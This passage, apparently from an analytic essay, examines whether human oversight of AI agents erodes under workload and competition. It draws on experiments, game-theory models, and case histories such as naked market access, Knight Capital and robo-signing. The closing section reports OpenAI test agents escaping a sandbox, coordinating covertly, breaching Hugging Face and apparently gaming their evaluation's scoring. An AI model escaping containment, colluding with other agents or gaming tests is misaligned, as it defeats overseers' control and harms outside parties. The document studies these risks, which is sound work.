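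The testers in the Anthropic experiment don't fit this description well, because the command was on their screen and one click would have stopped it. Yan's participants also had real control. An employee whose manager expects her to approve 400 orders a week is closer to a crumple zone, because she can reject orders but doesn't have time to check them properly. Laws that require human involvement could create more jobs like hers if employers add a reviewer just to comply.

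A person can also have time to check the work but see no sign that anything is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks didn't reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. If an employer blamed one of them for approving a hidden defect, the case would resemble Three Mile Island, except that a programmer can write another test.

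In the most closely related experiment, people supervised a delivery drone. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, showed 274 participants ten short flights that each ran into trouble. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all. Depending on the participant, a simulated AI system either left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. On the last flight, every action led to a crash.

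Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer a "pseudo-choice", which makes the overseer look responsible without letting her affect the outcome. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not whether others would blame them. But if an airline or a regulator still named the person with one available action as the one in charge, she would be in Elish's crumple zone.

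The shop's owner usually isn't in one when she has to pay for her agent's mistakes, because she chose the agent, set its limits and can switch it off. The employee who approves its orders may have had no say in any of this.

### A check that decayed, or one that was never strong

One interpretation of the weak performance in these experiments is that people start out as reasonable checks on automated systems and lose that ability as they use them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over. They recommend rotating overseers, building in pauses at important points and helping staff maintain their skills.

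The second interpretation is that people were never good at approving a stream of mostly harmless requests, and that a machine does it better. If so, rotating and training the people who approve requests would help only a little, and it would be sensible to replace them with an automated check.

In the tester experiment, refusals fell within a session, as the first reading predicts, but they started at only 17%. That low starting point favours the second reading, unless the testers had already picked up the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work with similar tools. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the same people caught visible failures and missed hidden ones, so they could still check the work but needed something to prompt them to do it.

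Approving requests is only one way to control an agent. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed it afterwards.

If the second reading is right, outcomes can become safer, with fewer harmful actions going through, while people lose authority. A principal has authority to the extent that what happens depends on what she decides. When a user of Claude Code approves a command without reading it, she still makes the decision, though carelessly. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier makes most of these decisions. It blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did, but it gives Anthropic a larger say in what the agent may do. The user keeps some authority because she can add her own prohibitions and can leave auto mode to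 run a command that it would never allow.

Yan's study illustrates the trade-off. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all seven, but it would also have stopped three actions that the day's tasks required, including the traveller's ride to the airport to catch her flight. She would also have been unable to buy the insurance if she wanted it.

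In the drone experiment, participants made better decisions only when they had a single action left to choose, and did no better with two than with six. The improvement came from removing the choice, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer in such a system. But their simulated AI was perfectly accurate, so the experiment can't show what a person contributes when the AI recommends the wrong action.

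Institutions that want a person to keep real authority over an AI agent need a way to detect when that person's approval is only nominal. In a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that a bank's claim about how much its agent does without human approval should fail if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". Outsiders could then test the claim, but the bank would also need to plant errors to see whether approvers catch them, since fast approvals alone don't prove carelessness.

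### An experiment that would separate the two readings

Researchers would have to follow people from the first day they work with an agent. They could find firms that have never used one and randomly divide the purchasing staff into two groups for six months. One group would approve every order the agent proposed, and the other would keep placing orders without it. Every few weeks, both groups would review a batch of the agent's orders containing a few planted errors, such as 2,000 kettles instead of 200. The software would cancel any planted order that someone approved.

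If both groups catch most of the errors in the first week and only the group working with the agent gets worse, that group's checking has declined. If both groups miss most of the errors from the start, their checking was never strong. The researchers should also record how many good orders each group refuses, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

A third group could review only the orders that an automated check had flagged. If this group caught a larger share of the errors in those orders than people who reviewed every order, the number of requests would be part of the problem, and it might still be worth keeping a person as a second check. Varying the number of agents per reviewer would also help answer Tomašev and colleagues' question of how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

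The experiment should include some planted orders that are wrong for a reason only the staff know, so that it measures authority as well as safety. For example, the owner may have promised a friend never to buy from a certain supplier again. An automated check would approve an order from that supplier because the price and quantity were normal. If the shop with the automated check made fewer accidental bulk orders of kettles but bought from that supplier more often, its purchasing would have become safer, but the owner's wishes would have had less influence on it.

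The researchers could also pay half of each group by the number of orders they complete. If checking fell faster among those people, pressure to work quickly would be one cause of the decline. Supporting the erosion claim requires evidence of this kind, but none of the experiments described here varied the pressure on people to keep up with a competitor.

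## Models of whether competition forces firms to delegate more and check less

The best-known arguments that competition will weaken human control over AI are made in prose, without formal models. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) presents a hypothetical story in which companies start by using AI for routine tasks while staff carefully check the results. After months or years with nothing to correct, the companies drop the checks to be more efficient. They then give the AI vaguer goals, such as planning a marketing campaign based on past successes, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose out to competitors that adopt them.

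Hendrycks names competition as the driving force, but the companies in his story stop checking because the checks no longer find anything. A company with no rivals might stop for the same reason. Hendrycks doesn't say whether the AI has become reliable or the reviewers have stopped noticing its mistakes.

Hendrycks also proposes a general mechanism, natural selection, which doesn't depend on what any manager intends. It requires that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. He applies these conditions to AI agents, but they could also apply to ways of checking agents. Shops check to different degrees, and they keep or copy procedures that seem to work. If shops that check less also grow faster, light checking will spread.

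It is disputed whether firms that delegate more and check less grow faster, and one of Hendrycks's own examples suggests that they may not. Microsoft had made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, but the browser still lost its users to competitors, partly because it had a reputation for being unstable and vulnerable to security threats.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. These systems serve people partly because they need people's work, and AI could remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to eventually make better and faster decisions about matters such as investments and supply chains. Companies with strict human oversight would then fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, perhaps until they can't compete at all.

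That is a good reason to delegate more, but not evidence that firms will check less. A shop can let its agent choose suppliers and still review the choices, unless reviewing costs more than it saves. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI work will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. If so, a firm that stops trying to check the work gives up very little, because it had already lost control when the work became too complex to review.

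*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that replacing managers with AI will seem inevitable because the alternative "courts immediate economic disadvantage", but it offers no model or data to support this. It mainly adds an explanation of why the change would be hard to reverse. Once AI sets the pace, firms need more of it to keep up, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes increasingly expensive. This could explain why firms would not resume checking even after suffering losses, but not why they would stop checking in the first place.

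Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not show that people have lost control, since they may still have the right to decide, be able to replace the system, and have institutions that can change the arrangement.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A shop owner who signs every order has formal authority over purchases but may have little influence on what the shop buys. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. Real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so an AI system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain it while managers keep the right to sign off.

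In Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are worthwhile. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The boss chooses for herself if she succeeds. If only the subordinate succeeds, she accepts his recommendation because a blind choice could be disastrous. He therefore makes the decision in practice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

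Suppose the owner signs all 400 of her agent's weekly orders but reads only 40. She can be informed about at most a tenth of them, so *E* is at most 0.1. The agent has a recommendation for every order, so *e* is 1. The agent therefore makes at least 90% of the decisions in practice.

This shows more precisely how a constraint can survive only on paper. The owner keeps the same right to refuse while *E* falls towards zero. Her right is still of some use if a customer's complaint can alert her in time to cancel an order or withdraw the agent's mandate. It becomes useless when she doesn't know enough to object before an order goes out and can't find out soon enough to act afterwards.

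A low *E* can also be a sensible choice. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss loses little by following a subordinate who shares her goals, and she saves the effort of investigating. The owner is in a similar position if her agent reliably buys what she would have bought, but she loses the ability to notice when it stops doing so.

Park adds a third party, the company that built the model. A business can change its prompts and procedures, but it can't undo the vendor's training, which made the model favour certain values. Park calls the recommendations the business can still get from the model its behavioural feasible set. He measures how far instructions must move a model from its usual behaviour before its recommendation changes. A model that favours one option 90% of the time needs a shift of at least 0.51 on his scale to reach even odds, and at 99% it needs 1.61. If the vendor's training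 allows only a smaller shift, no prompt will reverse the recommendation.

Park tested this with 20 business scenarios that put models under pressures such as a crisis or strong competition. He compared Meta's Llama before and after this training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the business had a legitimate reason to want a different one. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, though Park had no untrained versions for comparison. His experiments tested only the models' recommendations, which a manager can reject. But if she seldom does, the vendor holds some of the real authority over her decisions.

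### Staff who can refuse an order

Institutions also constrain their leaders, who need other people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about governments. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers and police officers can question or refuse orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces and can't antagonise them too much. Software that does the same work without objecting would remove this check, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to be part of its appeal to governments that value control.

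*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to seizures of power, which have usually needed the cooperation of many people. A small group with obedient AI systems could seize power with the help of far fewer. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes restoring this check on power by designing AI agents that refuse to break the law for their principals.

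Even a small chance of refusal matters when a plan needs many people. Suppose a company wants to reject valid refund claims and needs ten employees to do it. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting the plan, the chance that all ten go along is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If obedient software replaces nine of them, the chance that nobody objects rises to 90%. In practice, the employees' choices aren't independent, because one refusal may encourage others and fear of dismissal may keep all of them quiet.

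People's willingness to refuse orders is an unreliable check. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people have taken part in terrible crimes on behalf of states and ideologies. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents were more likely than language models to refuse to cheat, but some still cheated when asked. An employee may also refuse a lawful and sensible order.

Staff refusal constrains the principal, unlike the checks in the erosion claim. An owner who reviews her agent's orders protects herself from its mistakes, while an employee who might report her protects other people from her. She has little reason to pay for that protection, whether or not she has competitors. She may also remove it unintentionally by automating the job to save a salary.

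Competition could also affect whether developers restore the check. Hendrycks argues that an agent told never to break the law will generally do worse than one told not to get caught, because it has fewer options. So a developer whose customers want results may lose sales by building an agent that refuses to break the law. Whether it does depends on how often lawbreaking goes unpunished, which also affects whether firms check their agents' work for mistakes.

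### Hila's model of delegation and verification

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models the worry about competition as a formal game, although it concerns individual users rather than firms. It describes five ways of using AI, from working through the reasoning behind every answer to accepting whatever the system produces. Users move between these depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. People who care mainly about output may settle into accepting everything, because they don't find the errors that would have lowered their trust.

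In the central game, two users each decide whether to verify the AI's work or simply delegate. Hila ranks the outcomes for each user from best to worst:

1. She delegates while the other verifies.
2. Both verify.
3. Both delegate.
4. She verifies while the other delegates.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each user does better by delegating, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if both verified. In a large population, careful users can end up giving up checking because they can't keep up with the majority, which Hila calls delegation lock-in. In two alternatives Hila describes, a lasting minority of careful users may prevent complete lock-in, or institutions may make verification worthwhile through audits, disclosure rules and penalties.

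Hila ranks the model's payoffs but doesn't give them values or fit them to data. The ranking assumes that delegating beats verifying, and the verbal arguments don't prove this either. In the formula for lock-in, the benefit of delegating is the quality of the results divided by the effort, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people who delegate. Hila's equation has quality falling as more people delegate, but the accompanying text allows it to rise at first.

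For small groups, such as a start-up, Hila uses a different game in which members do best when everyone follows the same standard, and best of all when that standard is high. The outcome then depends on what members expect of one another. Jedlička (2026) discusses self-fulfilling prophecies in general in *Why do we need social singularity?*. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, managers who believe that everyone else has stopped checking may stop too, making the belief true.

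### A game with two firms

Hila's ranking holds for only some firms, and a small example with invented numbers can show which ones. Two kettle shops use agents to choose suppliers and handle complaints, and each must decide whether to keep checking its agents' work. All amounts are in thousands of pounds a year.

- Checking costs a shop *c* = 2.
- A shop that stops checking takes *g* = 3 in profit from a rival that still checks, for example by charging less.
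- Without checks, the agent's mistakes cause an additional expected loss of *D* = 10, such as injuries from faulty kettles.
- The shop bears a share *s* of that loss through compensation, fines or lost customers. Other people bear the rest.

| | *s* = 0.4 | *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both shops check | −2 each | −2 each |
| Only one shop checks | −5 for the shop that checks, −1 for the other | −5 for the shop that checks, −3 for the other |
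| Neither shop checks | −4 each | −6 each |

When *s* is 0.4, each shop's share of the loss is 4, and the payoffs now have Hila's ranking. A shop that stops checking improves its result from −2 to −1 if its rival checks, and from −5 to −4 if its rival has stopped. Both shops therefore stop, and each ends up at −4 when it could have had −2 if both had kept checking.

When *s* is 0.6, each shop's share is 6. Stopping checks would lower a shop's payoff from −2 to −3 if its rival checks, and from −5 to −6 if its rival doesn't. So both shops keep checking, even though they still compete for the same customers.

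In general, a shop that stops checking saves *c*, gains *g* and loses *sD* compared with continuing to check, so it stops if *c* + *g* > *sD*. If *sD* is also greater than *c*, both shops end up worse off than if both had kept checking. The trap therefore exists when *c* < *sD* < *c* + *g*, which with these numbers means a share *s* between 0.2 and 0.5.

The game also shows when competition is to blame for a shop's decision to stop checking. A shop with no rival has no *g* to gain, so it stops only if *c* is greater than *sD*. With a share of 0.4, it would keep checking, because stopping would save 2 but lose 4. If it had a rival, it would stop. With a share of 0.1, stopping would lose it only 1, so it would stop with or without a rival. The department behind Robodebt was in much the same position for years, since it had no competitor and the people who received its notices bore much of the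 harm.

With a share of 0.1, each shop is better off by 1 when neither checks, so the shops aren't in a trap. But customers and others bear an expected loss of 9 from each shop. An agreement between the shops would not help, because neither wants to go back to checking. Only those who bear the loss, or people acting for them, have a reason to object.

The game is played once, which may make it too pessimistic. Hila cites Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which players who met repeatedly did well by cooperating with those who had cooperated with them. Two shops that compete repeatedly could each keep checking as long as the other did. But each would need to know whether the other's staff were reading the orders, which is hard to see from outside.

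### When human checks catch little

*D* is only the loss that checking would have prevented, so it depends on how good the checks are. Suppose the agent's mistakes would cause an expected loss of 20 if nobody caught them. Reviewers who catch half of them prevent a loss of 10, which is the value of *D* in the example. If reviewers catch only one in twenty, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did after answering 50 or more requests, *D* falls to 1.

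Checking then costs 2 and saves 1. A shop that bore the entire loss would still be right to stop checking, as would a regulator who cared only about the total cost. Recorded human oversight would fall sharply, but safety would fall very little. Making shops more liable would not bring these reviewers back, though it would give the shops a reason to find a check that worked.

Suppose an automated check costs the same and catches 89% of the mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands. *D* is then 17.8, and a shop keeps the check if it bears more than about 28% of the loss, compared with 50% when reviewers catch half of the mistakes. A shop can therefore keep a better check under weaker liability.

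*D* also falls when the agent improves, since there are fewer mistakes to prevent. A shop can easily mistake this for a decline in its reviewers' attention, because reviewers report fewer errors in both cases.

Kulveit and colleagues also point out that firms have less reason to train people for a task when they expect AI to take it over. Ten years later, few employees may be able to judge the agent's work, so checking would cost more and catch fewer errors. Each yearly decision to check less could be correct given the staff available, even if the firm would have done better to keep training people.

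### How much a firm gains by not checking

The verbal arguments depend most on *g*. If it were 10 instead of 3, a shop would gain 12 by stopping its checks and lose at most 10, so it would stop even if it had to pay for all the harm. Liability for the full loss removes the trap only when *D* is greater than *c* + *g*. When *D* is smaller, a regulator who wants shops to keep checking must require it directly or impose penalties, such as closing the shop, that are larger than the harm.

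*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, describes ways AI agents could change *g*. If customers use agents that compare every shop's prices at almost no cost, competition in product markets may intensify. A shop that stopped checking and so cut its price by £1 could then attract far more customers than it would today.

Agents could also weaken competition. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also report similar evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. Shops whose agents avoid undercutting one another have less to gain from a small saving on checks.

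They also describe a race over the preferences firms give their agents. In bargaining, it can help to send a representative who is less eager to reach a deal than you are. Finding an employee with exactly the right preferences is hard, but a firm may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences fairly freely. If both sides choose stubborn agents, they may fail to reach deals that would have benefited both. A firm could review every message its agent sends and still take part in this race, because the agent would be doing what the firm asked.

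### Why careless firms might lose

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies greatly but spread only as fast as people and organisations could adapt. They argue that a firm doesn't gain an advantage simply by giving a better model more power. It has to build a useful product and reorganise its work around it, and a poorly controlled system will often make too many errors to be worth using.

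Narayanan and Kapoor agree that competition can make firms less safe, and they list American industries where it did, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Companies in these industries could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents, and customers couldn't easily tell which products were safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say the races ended when regulation made companies bear those costs, which corresponds to raising *s* in the game.

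Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars, where they think safety helped determine which companies succeeded. Uber had a lax safety culture, and it sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded aggressively until California suspended its driverless permits in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following year. Waymo was more cautious and became the leader.

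The example involves only a few companies, and one of them, Waymo, had the financial support of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A crash is also unusually easy to notice and to trace to the car's maker. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media developed differently. Companies competed to make their recommendation systems more engaging, and regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is hard to show that a particular product caused a particular harm.

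They conclude that races to cut safety are specific to particular industries and that regulators should deal with them industry by industry. The game supports this, since *s* can vary widely even within one company. If the kettle shop's agent orders 2,000 kettles by mistake, contract law leaves most of the loss with the shop. If it wrongly rejects a £20 refund claim, the customer will probably give up, and the shop may bear none of the loss. The shop therefore has a much stronger reason to check orders than refunds.

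Liability can also fail because the firm is too small to pay. Suppose a shop has £50,000 in assets and no insurance, and its agent chooses heaters that cause a fire with £1 million of damage. The shop can pay at most 5% of the loss, whatever a court orders. Requiring insurance would help if the insurer inspected the shop's checks on its agent or charged more when those checks were poor.

Narayanan and Kapoor also count audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs as forms of control, alongside human approval. A firm that replaces a tired reviewer with a strict spending limit has reduced human checking but may have improved its control. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis leaves out military AI, while Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armies will have to rely on automated systems because an army without them would be outmatched. No authority governs rival states the way a licensing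 authority governs taxi companies, which it can stop from operating if they are careless.

### What each side assumes

None of these authors gives values for *s*, *g* and *D*, but their arguments imply rough ones.

| | Share of the loss the firm bears (*s*) | Gain from not checking (*g*) | Loss that checks prevent (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Low, since firms can profit from breaking rules without getting caught | High, since firms that resist lose out | Low in the firm's eyes after a long run without corrections |
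| Kulveit and colleagues | Low, since AI faces few of the rules that apply to employing people | High enough to make careful firms uncompetitive | Low for each firm if people can't follow the work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Low, since the lasting harm falls on society as a whole | High and immediate | Low, since commerce moves too fast for people to understand |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | High where regulators act and people can trace the harm | Low, or negative if careless firms lose customers | High, since poorly controlled systems make costly errors |

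If careless firms lose customers, *g* is negative. With *g* at −1 and the other numbers unchanged, a shop keeps checking as long as it bears more than a tenth of the loss, and the trap disappears. With *g* at 10, the shop stops checking even if it bears the whole loss. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of *g*, which researchers could try to measure by testing whether firms that reduce their checks gain customers from similar firms that don't.

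The arguments for erosion also rely on a low *D*, which makes them less alarming in one respect, because if human checks prevent little harm, losing them does little harm in the short run. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about what happens when firms everywhere drop these checks and people's wishes no longer shape the economy. That loss doesn't appear in any one firm's accounts, so its *s* is close to zero and a firm has no financial reason to prevent it. This holds even if the firm's own agents never make a mistake.

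Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out the opposition that new technologies usually provoke. People who lose jobs or receive bad decisions may organise, go to court or vote for stricter rules, any of which could raise *s*. Jedlička thinks it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict.

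Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies that profit from replacing people will use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. On this view, firms also compete to lower *s*, their share of the loss. But the two shops would not always benefit from lower liability. With *s* at 0.6, both check and each ends up at −2. If they persuaded the government to lower it to 0.4, both would stop checking and each would end up at −4. They would gain only if *s* fell below 0.2, where neither shop checks and customers and others bear more than four-fifths of the loss.

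## Case reports of lent authority that was abused or exceeded, and what institutions did next

In the late 2000s, American stockbrokers could either check customers' orders before they reached the market, which took time, or let them through unchecked and win customers who wanted speed. A large share of trading went unchecked until regulators stopped the practice in 2011.

### Trading under a broker's identifier

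By law, an American stock exchange can admit a firm as a member only if it is a registered broker or dealer. A hedge fund usually isn't one, so the exchange won't deal with it directly, however well its programs trade. The sceptic puts AI in the same position. Brokers got round the rule by letting such customers trade under the broker's market participant identifier, the code that shows an exchange whose order it has received.

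*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how brokers gave customers access to exchanges. Some brokers passed customers' orders through their own systems first. Others offered "sponsored access", in which the orders went straight to the exchange. Some sponsored orders went through no checks beforehand, which people in the industry called "naked" access. The broker might rely only on the customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

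The research firm Aite Group estimated that sponsored access made up 50% of average daily trading in US shares and naked access 38%, according to press reports at the time. These figures are rough, and one brokerage gave a range of 10% to 38% for naked access.

Brokers and their customers both gained from skipping the checks. Customers could trade faster, in a market where some systems responded in less than a thousandth of a second. Exchanges charged high-volume members lower fees, so a broker could qualify for a discount by gathering many customers' orders under one identifier. The erosion claim predicts this kind of competitive pressure.

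The broker was already legally responsible for every trade under its identifier, whoever had sent the order. Brokers still lent their identifiers without checks, and the SEC worried that some didn't know what customers were doing in their name. It gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

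Real losses were smaller. In 2009 the brokerage Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits. In September 2008, a flood of mistaken orders from a single market participant briefly cut the price of Google's shares by as much as 93%.

The SEC proposed its rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November. Brokers had to comply by July 2011. A broker must now use controls that it runs itself to check each order before the order reaches the exchange, and must block orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes. It must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the commission, compared naked access to giving your car keys to an unlicensed friend, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC Adopts New Rule Preventing Unfiltered Market Access*.

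Nearly all of the 47 people and organisations that commented on the proposal supported its aim, and many of them were in the business. The brokerage Wedbush Securities argued in its letter that if every order had to pass through a filter, firms without filters would lose their advantage in speed. This may explain the support. In the kettle shops' game, the rule removes *g*, the gain from not checking while a rival still checks, so a broker that wanted to check all along no longer loses customers by doing so.

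The rule still lets hedge funds trade under a broker's identifier, but their orders have to pass through the broker's automated checks first.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a large brokerage in New Jersey, after the firm's own software malfunctioned. Knight used an automated router to send customers' orders to the markets. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had moved some of the router's code in 2005, which broke a function that it no longer meant to use but left in place. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly while preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. On 1 August, orders for that programme triggered the broken function.

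The router could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares, was left with several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and lost more than $460 million. The trades still belonged to Knight, and the losses nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

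Before the market opened that morning, one of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight had also reviewed its controls only superficially. It mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked, without asking what would happen if the router itself failed.

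Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was about a fortieth of what the firm had already lost. In the previous section's game, a firm that bears nearly all of a very large loss should keep checking. But a firm can weigh a check against the loss it would prevent only if it knows the danger exists, which the game leaves out. Knight had forgotten about a function it had stopped using years before.

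The rule led to about $80 million in fines in its first ten years, according to Law360 (2021), which complained that regulators gave too little formal guidance, leaving brokers to work out the standards from one penalty after another. The rule has lasted, and the *Market Access* page of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists new guidance on it from as recently as January 2025.

### Affidavits that nobody read

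In many American states, a bank has to go to court to take the house of someone who has stopped paying the mortgage. A bank employee swears in an affidavit that the bank holds the mortgage and that the borrower is behind, and a notary witnesses the signature. Judges routinely decide these cases on the documents, without a trial, so they rely on the employee having looked at the borrower's records, as sworn in the affidavit.

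In autumn 2010, allegations spread that large banks were having staff sign these documents unread, a practice known as robo-signing. Auditors at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which insured many of the loans, examined the five largest companies that handled them. Two 2012 reports from HUD's Office of Inspector General, *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* and *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews*, give some of the signing rates. The last column assumes an eight-hour day with no other work and no breaks.

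| Who signed or notarised | Reported rate | Time for each document |
|---|---|---|
| A team leader at Ally Financial | 400 affidavits a day | 72 seconds |
| Some signers at Wells Fargo | Up to 600 documents a day | 48 seconds |
| Notaries at Wells Fargo | Up to 1,000 documents a day | 29 seconds |
| Notaries at Bank of America | A target of 75 to 80 documents an hour, by one notary's account | 45 to 48 seconds |

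Most signers at Wells Fargo checked only that their own names were spelled correctly. Notaries stamped documents without seeing anyone sign them, and some notaries stamped unsigned documents. National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* adds that one manager at Bank of America signed about 8,800 documents a month in the summer of 2010.

Wells Fargo lent its name to the signers by giving them the title "vice president of loan documentation", which carried no duty or power except signing. One had come straight from jobs at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. The title made the signature count as the bank's sworn word, whether or not the signer knew anything about the loan. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* reports that Beth Ann Cottrell, a Chase employee, testified that she lacked personal knowledge of the documents but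 had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

Many of the affidavits that signers had not read were also unreliable. Auditors asked Chase for documents supporting the amounts borrowers owed, as stated in 36 affidavits. Chase could provide them for only four, and three of those four affidavits stated the wrong amount.

The pressure came from volume and deadlines. Signers at Wells Fargo told senior managers that they couldn't handle the work. In March 2008 the bank responded by cutting the processing time for an affidavit from 5–7 days to 1–2. Documents would arrive by 9 a.m. and had to be ready by noon, and a manager suggested setting aside 30 minutes a day. At 100 affidavits a day, that would have left a signer 18 seconds for each.

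One mid-level manager tried to find out how many staff the job really required. She planned a two-week study in which she and her team would read and verify each affidavit before signing it. Within days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed and told her to go back to signing affidavits unread. The approvals were nominal, because the bank had enough staff to sign the affidavits but not to do the reading that signers were attesting to.

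Like the Robodebt scheme, the affidavits show that cost and workload alone can cause checking to fail. The affidavits didn't involve AI. The audits don't describe banks competing for customers, and homeowners generally don't choose the company that handles their mortgage.

### What the banks had to change

Staff complaints hadn't stopped the practice, but borrowers' lawyers had more success by questioning signers under oath, including Ally's team leader, Jeffrey Stephan, in December 2009 and June 2010. By October 2010, Ally, Bank of America and Chase had announced temporary halts to foreclosures or evictions in the states that required a court case.

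Some of the changes were superficial. Wells Fargo began training its signers that October, but the same people kept signing, and they checked figures against an on-screen summary instead of the bank's underlying records. ProPublica found that Ally's mortgage arm, GMAC, continued to rely on documents Stephan had signed.

In March 2012 the federal government and 49 states filed a $25 billion settlement with the five companies. The Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* sets out the terms. The companies owed $20 billion in relief for homeowners, such as reductions in their mortgage debt, and $5 billion in cash, of which about $1.5 billion would go to people who had lost their homes. An independent monitor would publish regular reports, and the companies would face penalties of up to $1 million for a violation and up to $5 million for some repeated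 ones.

The settlement also dealt with the reasons people hadn't read the documents. It required signers to review the evidence themselves before signing, and companies to train them. Companies could no longer pay staff or outside firms by volume, or in any other way that encouraged haste. Requiring only a human signature would have achieved nothing, because the banks already had millions of signatures. Employers who have a person approve an AI agent's work could repeat the banks' mistake if they set a target of 80 approvals an hour.

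### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, with some of their safeguards reduced for the test. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

The attackers spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to tests of hacking skill. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. It estimated that around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and that some 700 of them joined the attack. Exame's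 *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes the limits of that inquiry. METR had a great many records to review, used AI agents to help read them, and had no records of some activity.

Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for solutions to the test, while METR concluded that they were working together to manipulate its scoring. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a good result on a task OpenAI had set them, by means it hadn't authorised.

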